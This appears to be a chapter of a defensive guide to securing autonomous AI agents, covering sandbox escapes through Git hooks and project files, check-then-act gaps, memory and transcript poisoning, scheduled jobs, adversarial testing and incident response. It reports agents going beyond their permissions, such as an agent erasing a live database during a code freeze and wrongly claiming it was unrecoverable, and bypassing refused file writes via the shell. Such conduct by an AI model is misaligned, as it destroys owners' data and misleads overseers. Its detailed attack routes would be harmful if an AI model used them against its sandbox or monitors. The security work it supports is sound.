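Cursor had an earlier flaw of the same kind. MITRE's *CVE-2026-26268* (2026) reports that, before version 2.5, an agent could write to a project's `.git` settings, including hooks that Git runs automatically. When Git next ran such a hook, its command ran outside the sandbox.

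*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026), a summary of Pillar's research, includes a later Git flaw that Cursor fixed in 3.0.0. Git can keep its settings in a folder with a different name, so rules that protected particular paths did not cover them. In another case, the agent changed the Python interpreter in a project's virtual environment, a folder that holds the project's own copy of Python and its libraries. Cursor's Python extension, which ran outside the sandbox, then ran that interpreter while looking for available versions of Python.

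Google's Antigravity had a similar problem with a code editor task file that the host later ran automatically. Google judged the flaw difficult to exploit and downgraded the report. But hidden instructions in someone else's project could lead an agent to write such a file, and developers routinely open other people's projects.

Some harnesses also run commands from project files when they start. Check Point Research's *RCE and API Token Exfiltration Through Claude Code Project Files* notes that opening a conversation in Claude Code starts every MCP server in the project's configuration file by running the command listed there. An agent that can edit this file in one session can choose what the harness runs at the start of the next, unless the harness asks the user for approval again after the file changes.

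Cohen and colleagues argue that an agent's reach includes every file it can write that the host later trusts. Pillar has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells a product that monitors these handoffs from agent to host, but vendors fixed most of the flaws in the series. An owner can test the claim on her own machine by listing the files the agent can write and checking which programs read them.

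### When the facts change between the check and the action

A *time-of-check to time-of-use* error, or TOCTOU, occurs when a program checks a condition and then acts on the result after the condition has changed. In the classic example, a privileged program checks that a user is allowed to open a file and then opens it by name. Between the two steps, an attacker replaces the file with a link to one the user isn't allowed to open.

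An agent leaves the same kind of gap between tool calls while the model generates its next action. For instance, the support agent might read a customer's email address, spend a few seconds writing a reply, and then send it even though the customer has just reported the address as stolen.

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how common such gaps are. They started with 97 tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark and removed the prompt injection tasks and those that needed fewer than two tool calls, leaving 66. They read the correct sequence of calls for each task and judged that 56 contained a possible TOCTOU error, because an earlier call read something that a later call assumed was unchanged.

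They then tested three defences with GPT-4o as the main model:

- Prompt rewriting rephrases the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later. It reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53 out of 66. The requests were explicit, which left the planner little choice of tools.
- State integrity monitoring uses a model to label risky pairs of tools in advance, then stops the agent when it is about to use such a pair. It detected 25% of the vulnerable sequences among AgentDojo's correct answers, but only 14% among the agent's own plans.
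- Tool fusing combines a risky pair into one tool that checks and acts without returning to the model in between. In the Slack tasks, it shortened the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

The monitor did poorly because it used only the tools' descriptions, whereas the researchers also used the request and the plan. Fusing pairs worked much better, but someone must first identify the right ones, and a brief gap remains.

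With all three defences, the share of executed runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. The 12% is puzzling, since 55 of the 66 plans, or 83%, were vulnerable. It may count only the plans the monitor flagged, because the monitor detected 14% of the 55, which is about 8 plans, or 12% of 66. If so, both figures leave out many vulnerable runs. The study also measured opportunities for an attack, not successful attacks.

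Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, extended the work to agents that operate a web browser. An agent observes a page in state s_c, chooses an action a, and carries it out when the page is in state s_u. Bind(a, s) is the button or value that the action refers to in state s. An error occurs when

s_c ≠ s_u and Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u)

The page can change after the agent decides but before it acts, so the same action applies to something else. In one test, the user asked the agent to buy a ticket if it cost no more than $600. The page showed $500 while the agent was deciding, then changed to $700 before the agent clicked.

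The researchers tested ten open-source agents on nine pages they had built and five real websites. Every agent failed on at least one of three kinds of change: a moved or covered button, an updated value, or an expired code or form. Agents that clicked on screen coordinates did worst when the layout changed. Agents that selected a named page element often handled layout changes, but no design prevented errors from the other two kinds of change.

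Jiang and colleagues propose recording changes to the page while the model plans and checking the record immediately before the action. If the record shows a relevant change, the agent stops and alerts the user. This shortens the gap between checking the page and acting from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second, and they report that it substantially reduced unintended actions in the one agent they added it to. It also causes extra interruptions on busy pages, where a changing advertisement can stop an action it doesn't affect.

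Few studies of agents have addressed this problem. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveyed 39 papers and found only these two on TOCTOU. It connects them with studies of permissions that outlast a task and of MCP tools whose behaviour changes after approval. In each case, someone checks once and then trusts the result indefinitely. Fusing two tool calls can't help when several days separate the check from the action, but a job can apply the same idea when it runs by rechecking the facts and acting in a single operation.

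### Stored text that comes back as a request

Text that an agent stores can remain after the record of its source is lost. For example, the agent copies text from a stranger's email into its notes, and weeks later the harness adds those notes to the model's input without any sign that a stranger wrote them. Rules against trusting outside text no longer apply, because the text appears to come from the agent or its owner.

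*Hidden in Memory* describes how a document, web page or code repository can cause an assistant to store a false memory about its user, which stays dormant until it resurfaces in later conversations. Stored text can lose the record of where it came from, and it can also gain authority. He, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Context Gets Root* that text carried over by a harness can return with the same authority as a user's request.

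Saved sessions have the same weakness. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the command-line coding agents Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. When resuming a session, all three accepted a forged entry in the saved transcript as a message from the user. An owner should therefore treat the transcript as a sensitive file and keep it where the agent's own commands can't change it.

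Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates*, combine lost origin with a scheduled job. Their example uses OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that runs continuously:

1. An attacker sends the owner an email with a tip about a "daily health-check". The text includes a web address that the attacker controls.
2. The agent summarises the email in its memory and keeps the address.
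3. Days later, the owner asks the agent to set up the health check from that email.
4. The agent creates a daily job that reports to the attacker's address. OpenClaw allows only the owner to schedule jobs, and it accepts this one because the owner asked for it.

The scheduler then runs the job every day without further involvement from the attacker. The owner requested a health check but didn't choose where the reports would go. This is another confused deputy problem, since the agent uses the owner's scheduling rights on behalf of whoever wrote the email.

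In a small test, the researchers gave a model the stored note, the owner's request and OpenClaw's standard warning about outside content. The model produced a valid job with the attacker's address in 19 of 20 trials, and in 7 of 10 trials of a two-stage version. The test used only one unnamed model, and the owner's request pointed to the email, so the results are weak evidence about other models or requests that don't point to it. They do show that a warning in the model's input can fail to prevent this attack.

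### A gate that tracks where text came from

Maloyan and Namiot propose keeping a record of sources outside the model, where the model can't edit it. When the agent derives a new item from several others, the new item inherits all their sources. A summary of an email therefore keeps the sender's label, and so does a tool call that the model writes after reading the summary.

Before any consequential action, such as sending a message, writing a file or scheduling a job, a gate examines everything that contributed to it. Let Π be the set of sources behind the action and T the set of sources the owner trusts. The main rule is

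allow the action only if Π ⊆ T, or the owner has approved this exact action

The approval must come through a separate device whose messages the agent cannot imitate. Each approval covers one action with its exact arguments, works once and expires. If the runtime can't identify a source, the gate refuses the action. In the health-check example, Π includes the email's sender, so the gate would block the job until the owner saw the address and approved it.

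The researchers prove that the gate enforces this rule under seven assumptions. The most demanding assumption is that every relevant read and write passes through one of ten monitoring points. A plug-in that bypasses them would also bypass the gate, so the design still needs a sandbox around the agent.

Much of the proposal remains untested. Nobody has deployed it, and the researchers' adapter covers only five of the ten monitoring points, those around the scheduling path. Their 42 tests check the gate's decisions, a small part of the adapter, and whether OpenClaw's source code matches the researchers' description of it. The tests don't measure how well the gate would withstand an attacker who adapts to it. The researchers have preregistered a study to measure this, which includes 50 harmless tasks to measure how much useful work the gate blocks.

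That last measurement matters because the gate treats everything in the model's current input as a contributor. If the support agent has read a stranger's ticket, every later reply in that session has an untrusted source and needs approval. With that many requests, the owner would be more likely to approve them carelessly, and a harmful address can look ordinary even to an owner who reads every request. The gate therefore works better for scheduling and configuration changes, which are rare, than for everyday replies.

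### A job that outlives its owner's access

Suppose Priya's company has 1,000 customer records, and she is allowed to read the 40 that belong to her customers. On Monday, she asks the support agent to email her on Friday evening with a spreadsheet of those customers' failed exports. The agent creates a job that lists the 40 customers by number. On Wednesday, Priya moves to another department and loses access to all customer records, but nobody remembers the job.

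| Arrangement | What the job can read on Friday | What Priya receives | Whose name the database logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions frozen on Monday | 40 records | Data on 40 customers | Priya's |
| Permissions checked again on Friday | None | A notice that the job failed | Priya's, with a refusal |
| General service account | 1,000 records | Data on 40 customers | The service account's |

With frozen permissions, removing Priya's access has no effect on work she has already scheduled. An agent can freeze permissions unintentionally, for example by storing a long-lived token with the job. Instead, the job should store her identity and the operation she requested, then obtain a fresh token on Friday from a server that looks up her current permissions. A refresh token works only if the server repeats that lookup each time the job uses it.

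Checking permissions again gives the right result here, but it can also stop work that the company still needs. If a manager relied on the spreadsheet, Priya's move would end a legitimate report. A partial loss of access is harder to notice. If Priya had kept 10 of her 40 customers, a job that skipped the forbidden records would send a spreadsheet of 10 customers that looked complete. The job should compare the records it can read with the expected records and report any difference.

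The service account keeps the job running without checking whether Priya should still receive the results. It also gives the job access to 960 records she could never read, so the job could read them if a hidden instruction changed the list on Monday. For work that belongs to the company, a task-specific account limited to the 40 records is safer. The job still needs a current employee who is responsible for it, and it should check on Friday that the recipient is allowed to see the data.

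Frozen permissions make sense for a few commitments that should survive a staff change, such as a payment that two people have approved. The company should then freeze the permission to make that exact payment to that recipient, not the general right to make payments.

### Rules for pending work, and what they cost

The most important rule is to check again when the job runs. The harness should confirm the requester's permissions, the recipient and the facts that justified the action, as close to the time of the action as it can. Some jobs will fail at night as a result, so the company needs a reliable way to tell someone. If the permission server is down, a job that changes or deletes data should wait. The owner can let a low-risk read proceed on the result of a recent permission check if a delay would do more harm.

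Each job should also record its origin, including who requested it and any outside text that influenced it. OpenClaw's *Memory architecture* describes a simple form of this for stored notes. Each note has a source label in a database column that the model can't change by writing text. The label shows whether the note came from OpenClaw's owner, the agent, the system or an untrusted source such as a web page. Labels take effort to maintain, especially when a note combines several sources, and they provide protection only if a program checks them before acting.

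Every scheduled job needs an expiry date and a named owner. Rashidi describes PORTICO, a system that gives an agent time-limited permissions and withdraws them as soon as the subtask ends. A scheduled job can likewise receive its permissions when it starts and lose them when it finishes. The expiry date then limits how many more times it can start. However, a useful job will stop if its owner forgets to renew it, so the scheduler should warn her beforehand. A job also shouldn't be able to extend its own expiry or create other jobs, because it could then continue indefinitely.

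An agent should not be able to change configuration that other programs execute, including hooks, editor tasks, build scripts, Git settings, virtual environments and the harness's own settings. The owner has to enforce this in the operating system or the sandbox. Li, Huang and colleagues found that the coding agents they tested put access checks in individual tools, so an agent could use the shell to make a write that the file tool had refused.

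This rule interferes most with software development, where editing build scripts is often the task. The agent can propose the change in a separate copy of the project, and a person can review it before any program outside the sandbox reads it. Review takes time and can miss one harmful line in a long change, so programs that run the result should also have few permissions.

Finally, the owner should be able to list all pending work in one place. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, count task lists, credentials, commitments and trigger conditions among the things that determine what a continuously running agent will do next. These may sit in the system scheduler, the harness, a database and a project folder, so a list from the harness alone is incomplete. The simplest approach is to make the agent schedule everything through one small service and block the other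 routes. That service becomes another component to maintain, and an outage delays every job. For Priya's spreadsheet, its entry could look like this:

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Requested by | Priya, on Monday, in a direct message |
| Outside text involved | None |
| Action | Read failed exports for 40 listed customers and email one spreadsheet |
| Recipient | Priya |
| Permissions | Priya's, as they stand when the job runs |
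| Runs | Once, on Friday at 18:00 |
| Expires | Friday at 20:00, even if the job has not run |
| Responsible person | Priya, then her team leader if she changes role |
| If any check fails | Send nothing and notify the responsible person |

The two-hour limit prevents the job from running the following week if the scheduler is down on Friday evening. When Priya changes department on Wednesday, the company can also search this list for her name and let her team leader decide whether to cancel the job or take it over.

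## Testing the limits, watching the agent and taking permissions back

An owner can apply every limit described so far and still leave a gap, such as an old grant, a loose sandbox rule or a token that grants more access than its name suggests. Watching the agent won't reveal a gap that it never uses, so the owner has to try the forbidden operations herself.

### Trying each forbidden operation directly

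The inventory of what the agent can reach supplies the test cases. Every operation that the task doesn't need should now fail, and the owner can check this without involving the model:

1. **Prepare disposable targets.** Work in a copy of the system, or create something in the real one that nobody needs, such as an empty storage volume. If the test finds a gap, it will really delete or change the target.
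2. **Log in as the agent.** Use its own database login, tokens and operating-system account, from the machine or sandbox where it runs.
3. **Confirm that permitted operations work.** If the login can't read the tickets table either, a failed write may only mean that the password is wrong.
4. **Attempt each forbidden operation.** Send the query, request or command straight to the service, without going through the harness or the MCP server.
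5. **Record what refused it.** The refusal should come from the database, operating system, network filter or provider. A refusal from the harness closes only one route.
6. **Check the target from another account.** A tool's reply can be wrong, as when ProxySQL returned an ordinary query result after renaming a table.

For the support agent, the list might begin like this:

| Forbidden operation | Attempted with | What should stop it | How to confirm |
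|---|---|---|---|
| Change a ticket by SQL | The agent's database login | PostgreSQL | Read the row as an administrator |
| Read another customer's exports | The same login | Row-level security, by returning no rows | Check as an administrator that the rows exist |
| Open the engineer's saved keys | A script in the sandbox | The sandbox | Plant a file with unique text there and search the output for it |
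| Contact an outside address | A script in the sandbox | The network filter | Check the logs of a server the owner controls |
| Delete a storage volume | The hosting token | The provider | Look at the provider's dashboard |

The support agent's database role makes transactions read-only by default, and PostgreSQL rejects a write for that reason before it checks the role's grants. To test the grants, the tester should switch this default off, as any session can, then retry the write and accept only a "permission denied" error.

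PocketOS could have tested the token meant for web domains by trying to delete an empty volume with it. The deletion would have succeeded, showing the company that the token could also delete volumes. The owner should repeat these tests whenever a credential, role, MCP server or provider's API changes.

### What the model adds

Direct tests cover only the operations on the owner's list. An agent may find a route that isn't on it, for example by combining two permitted tools or using a forgotten password. The owner should therefore also run the agent in the same test copy, with ordinary tasks and with planted instructions, and check the targets in the same way. These runs also show whether the agent can still do its job and what it tries after a refusal. If the model declines to attempt an operation, the run doesn't show whether the permissions would have stopped it.

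A test can make an agent look safer than it will be in use if the test prompt states the agent's limits and users' prompts don't. Rashidi describes a study of unrequested actions that covered 500 scenarios, four agent products and six models, in about 7,500 runs. Removing the sentence that stated what the agent was authorised to do raised the rate of unrequested actions on Claude Code from 0.0% to 17.1%.

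A model can also help the tester by suggesting other ways to write a forbidden command. ShellSieve, another system in Rashidi's review, tested 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub this way, running each suggestion in a sandbox to see whether it worked. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were vulnerable, depending on the type of bypass.

### AuthorityLens: measuring results instead of settings

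*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) examined what the coding agents Codex (OpenAI), Gemini CLI (Google) and OpenCode (open source) could actually do under different settings. The paper defines authority as the power a system grants to perform operations or make binding decisions over protected resources. It measures authority by outcomes, so blocking a file editor does not reduce an agent's authority if the agent can make the same change from a command line.

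The Agent-599 portfolio contains 599 outcomes: 146 involving files and content, 107 execution environments, 99 software development and delivery, 83 hosts, networks and services, 62 applications and business records, 57 identity and access, and 45 data systems. Each has a fixed starting state and a condition for success. A deletion counts only if the intended files are gone and certain other files remain. A deployment counts only if the running application changes, and replacing a credential counts only if the new one works and the old one doesn't.

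For each outcome, the researchers looked for the smallest group of participants that could bring it about. A participant might be the agent, a person who approves its request or a model that reviews it. The researchers supplied the approvals themselves, so the results don't depend on whether a reviewer would have agreed. Let X be the portfolio, X_C the outcomes possible under configuration C, and m_C(x) the smallest number of participants needed for outcome x. The two main measures are

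v_C = |X_C| / |X| and m̄_C = (1 / |X_C|) × Σ m_C(x), summed over all x in X_C

The first is the share of the portfolio that the system can bring about at all, and the second is the average number of participants it needs.

| Configuration | One participant | Two | Three | Not possible | Average (m̄) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex Ask (user approves) or Auto (model approves) | 318 | 279 | 0 | 2 | 1.47 |
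| Codex Full Access | 599 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| OpenCode Build or Plan | 537 | 0 | 0 | 62 | 1.00 |
| Gemini Default | 79 | 473 | 0 | 47 | 1.86 |
| Gemini Default with model review | 11 | 68 | 473 | 47 | 2.84 |
| Gemini Auto-edit | 170 | 382 | 0 | 47 | 1.69 |
| Gemini Auto-edit with model review | 11 | 159 | 382 | 47 | 2.67 |
| Gemini Yolo | 545 | 7 | 0 | 47 | 1.01 |
| Gemini Yolo with model review | 11 | 534 | 7 | 47 | 1.99 |
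| Gemini Plan | 69 | 7 | 0 | 523 | 1.09 |
| Gemini Plan with model review | 11 | 58 | 7 | 523 | 1.95 |

The names of the settings are a poor guide to these results. Codex's Full Access adds only two possible outcomes, but 279 others no longer need approval. OpenCode's Plan mode allows exactly what Build allows, because it restricts the built-in file editor but leaves the command line available. Gemini's Plan mode removes the command line, which cuts the possible outcomes from 552 to 76.

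Adding agents doesn't necessarily add a check. OpenCode's Explore helper, which is meant to look through code, could cause all 537 outcomes on its own. Codex's reviewing model could cause 134 outcomes without the agent it was supposed to review.

Chen and colleagues also found that Codex's check on forced deletions missed a command if the agent sent it to a shell that was already running. The agent could then delete files in its workspace without the review the check was meant to require. The sandbox still stopped it from deleting files outside the workspace. OpenCode's check on files outside the workspace had a similar gap, and there was no sandbox to stop the agent. The researchers reported these findings to both developers on 25 September 2026, and their paper records no confirmation from either.

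The study combines experiments with a reading of each product's source code, so the researchers may have missed a route. If they did, a system can do more than the table shows, or do it with fewer participants. The counts also weight every outcome equally and don't distinguish careless reviewers from careful ones. They apply to particular versions in a prepared environment, so owners still have to test their own installations.

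### Why a 0% attack rate may not last

Prompt injection benchmarks are narrower tests. InjecAgent gives an agent prepared inputs that contain planted instructions and measures how often the agent follows those instructions. AgentDojo runs the whole task in a simulated environment, where tool calls change things like bank accounts and calendars. Both normally use attacks written in advance, so a 0% result, such as SEAgent's, means none of those attacks worked.

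A defence can achieve that by recognising the style of the attacks. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, tested this by letting the attacks adapt. A language model looked at earlier attempts and how often they had succeeded, suggested why the others had failed, and wrote a new one. It had six rounds per target and didn't know which defence it faced. These are the shares of attacks that succeeded against agents running GPT-4o-mini:

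| Defence | AgentDojo's fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard (filters outside text) | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI (filters outside text) | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter (filters outside text) | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT (limits actions and screens text) | 2.6% | 6.4% |

Progent, which checks every tool call against a policy, did better than the filters, with an attack success rate of 7.7%. Its developers measured 1.0% in their own AgentDojo test, but the set-ups differed. PIGuard and ProtectAI also reduced the rate at which agents completed ordinary tasks by a quarter to a half.

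A defence may score well because the model already resists the attacks. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted almost all the fixed attacks with no added defence, so every defence tested on it looked good. Results also depend on the user's request. With PIGuard in place, adaptive attacks succeeded in 17.3% of cases when the user specified exactly what to do, and in 54.2% when she told the agent to follow whatever a document said. Owners should include vague requests like the second in their tests.

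GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, but newer ones have the same weakness. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven web agents on 1,024 tasks. The original attacks succeeded in 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks. When the attacker could make up to 64 attempts per task, the rate rose to 30.66% for Sonnet 5, 65.23% for GPT-5.5, and between 78.81% and 95.41% for the others. Attacks that had to change something, not just influence the agent's answer, succeeded less often (7.90% for Sonnet 5 and 28.52% for GPT-5.5). Those lower rates are closer to the risk of privilege escalation.

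Attackers with more resources do even better. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. Some owners may never face an attacker with as much computing power as these researchers used. But six rounds were enough in the tests by Ma and colleagues, so a determined amateur could also succeed.

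Reports should therefore give the number of attempts alongside any score. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries and 66% at the maximum budget. Even a test labelled "adaptive" may use a weak attacker. In the same paper, an existing attack succeeded in 2 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios, while the paper's own attack succeeded in 6.

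Surapani and colleagues argue that benchmarks should also measure what an agent can do after it obeys a planted instruction, and they found no standard benchmark that does. An attack that succeeds 5% of the time matters far more if the agent can delete a database than if it can only read public web pages.

### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose the owner runs 300 trials with the model and finds no escalation. If each trial independently has probability p of an escalation, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

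(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.99%

Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a quick estimate. For a hypothetical agent that takes 1,000 actions a day, a rate of 0.99% means about ten escalations a day. The true number could be zero, but 300 trials without an escalation aren't enough to rule out ten.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound | Escalations a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
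| 30 | 9.5% | 95 |
| 300 | 0.99% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 1 |
| 15,000 | 0.02% | 0.2 |

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- **The trials are independent.** If the owner runs 30 tasks ten times each, and each task always ends the same way, she has only 30 useful trials, and the bound is 9.5%.
- **The trials resemble real use.** Each trial must carry the same risk as one real action, and the model, instructions and permissions must stay the same.
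- **The tester notices every escalation.** Checking only the agent's final answer would miss many.
- **Nobody adapts.** An attacker who can retry needs only one success. At 1% per independent attempt, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defences meant to keep secrets out of a model's replies, using an adaptive attacker. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed, while a check in ordinary application code let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. The formula would give an upper bound of 0.02% on the attack success rate, but it assumes independent attempts, and this attacker learned from each failure. The result is good evidence for checks outside the model, though it concerns leaked text, not tool calls.

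Direct refusal tests don't need this arithmetic. If the agent lacks a grant, the database refuses the same request every time, so testing each operation once is enough until the configuration changes.

### Combinations that nobody has tested

Published research is of limited help to an owner who combines several defences. Rashidi sorted 39 papers on the security of coding agents into 17 categories:

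| Papers in each category | Categories |
|---|---|
| 6 | Escape and adversarial benchmarks; access control and capabilities |
| 5 | Isolation |
| 4 | MCP threats and defences |
| 2 | Weaknesses in policy enforcement; time-of-check to time-of-use errors; systems-security perspectives; identity and delegated credentials; foundations of prompt injection |
| 1 | Harness evaluation; records of execution; outbound network control; analysis of agent-written code; unrequested actions; skill and plug-in packaging; foundations of jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety training); agents' awareness of safety |

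He found five gaps between these categories:

1. No paper compares a sandbox with an access-control system on the same attacks, or tests whether the two work better together.
2. No isolation or access-control paper tests its defence against the bypasses that ShellSieve found in real command lists.
3. Researchers study time-of-check errors separately from MCP tools that change after approval, although rechecking just before use might help with both.
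4. Every enforcement system assumes that its policy is correct, and no paper measures how often people write policies that allow too much.
5. Nobody has tested whether access controls would stop the unrequested actions that researchers have measured.

Rashidi acknowledges that his search wasn't exhaustive, so "nobody" refers only to these 39 papers. AuthBench, which tests whether models can write least-privilege permissions, already covers part of the fourth gap. But the first gap affects almost every owner who follows the usual advice to use several layers. She can test her own combination in a disposable copy by turning off one layer at a time and repeating the forbidden operations. If an operation then succeeds, only that layer was stopping it.

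### What to log and when to raise an alarm

Testing can't find everything, so the owner also needs to notice an escalation when it happens, and the agent's own account isn't enough for that. *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides from UT Austin, describes how an agent on the coding platform Replit erased a live database in July 2025, during a freeze on code changes. The agent said the data couldn't be restored, but the restore worked. The slides recommend recording the expected effect before an action, the approval and rechecked conditions when it runs, and the observed effect afterwards.

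An investigator needs at least five facts about each call:

| Record | Where to get it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Requester | The login session or job record | One customer's request reached another customer's data |
| Credential used | The service that accepted it | The agent used a token meant for another job |
| Exact arguments | The harness, with secrets removed | The recipient or file wasn't the one the user named |
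| Observed effect | The database or provider | The call changed 300 rows instead of 3 |
| Origin of the instruction | The harness's record of sources | The recipient's address came from a stranger's ticket |

Each entry should also include the decision of any per-call check and an identifier that links the harness's log to the service's. Without that link, a service may accept a valid credential while nobody can tell whose request led to the call. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Strata and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person in all their systems.

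The agent's account must not be able to change or delete the log. The harness can send entries to a separate service that only accepts additions. The log will contain personal data, so the owner should restrict who can read it and decide how long to keep it.

Some events deserve an immediate alert:

- A service records an action that has no matching call in the harness's log. This can expose an agent that has gone around its tools or a stolen credential.
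- After a refusal, the agent reaches the same object with another tool or credential.
- A recipient, address or command that first appeared in outside text turns up in a call that sends or changes something.
- The agent creates a scheduled job, hook, token or account, or changes its own settings.
- A call affects far more records than usual.
- Someone uses a decoy token. The owner can leave a worthless one where the agent might find it, since no legitimate task needs it.

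Software can also learn what an agent normally does and flag departures from it. Rashidi's review reports that Agent-Sentry stopped 94.3% of successful injections in tests and allowed 95.1% of harmless runs. At that rate, if an agent had 1,000 harmless runs a day, Agent-Sentry would stop 49 of them. Alerts from simple rules about a few serious events are easier to take seriously.

### Taking permissions back in order

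When an alert is real, the owner should cut off the agent's access before cleaning up, because a running agent can undo the cleaning.

1. **Revoke tokens.** Start with refresh tokens, so that the agent can't get replacements, then revoke its access tokens and keys. Include every credential it could read, not only those it used. Some services accept a revoked token until it expires, so block the agent's account there too.
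2. **End running sessions.** Stop the harness, its sub-agents and its sandboxes. In PostgreSQL, changing a role's password doesn't close connections that are already open, so the administrator must end those separately. If possible, save a copy of the sandbox for the investigation, but not if this keeps the agent running.
3. **Suspend pending jobs.** Check the system scheduler, the harness, the database and any message queues. Keep the jobs suspended until someone has reviewed them.
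4. **Inspect the files the agent changed.** Compare them with a copy from before the incident, including hooks, build files, stored memories and saved transcripts. Use a clean machine and don't open the project in an editor, because that could run a command the agent left behind.

If a destructive job is about to run under another account, the owner should depart from this order and pause the scheduler first, because revoking the agent's tokens won't stop the job. Surapani and colleagues list the automatic cancellation of sub-agents, cached data and pending calls as an unsolved problem, so the owner should write down where these are before an incident. She should also rehearse the procedure and then check that every attempt to use the old credentials fails.

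### Undo windows and backups

Revoking an agent's permissions doesn't undo what it has already done. For deleted data, the quickest remedy is an *undo window*, a period during which the provider keeps deleted items and can restore them. Railway now keeps volumes deleted through its API for 48 hours. If an agent deletes a volume at 18:00 on Friday and the staff return at 9:00 on Monday, 63 hours have passed and the window has closed. The owner can ask for a longer window or arrange weekend alerts. The agent's credential must not be able to shorten the window or empty the trash, which the owner can check by testing it on a disposable item.

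Researchers are also building sandboxes that can undo an agent's changes. Among the systems in Rashidi's review, DeltaBox can save or restore an agent's state in a few milliseconds, and another sandbox reversed every change in its developer's own tests. These tools work for files and settings inside the sandbox, but they can't recall an email or make a stolen key secret again, so actions that could have such effects need to be checked beforehand.

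Backups protect against damage that nobody notices until the undo window has closed. The owner should keep them in a separate account, preferably with a different provider, and the agent should not be able to read any credential that can delete or overwrite them. A backup service can log in to the database with read permission and copy the data out, so the database server never needs a password for the backups. The owner should also keep several dated versions, because a nightly backup will copy any records the agent has corrupted.

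She should also restore a backup into an empty system from time to time, using only the credentials that would survive an incident. The exercise shows how long recovery takes and how old the newest usable copy is.
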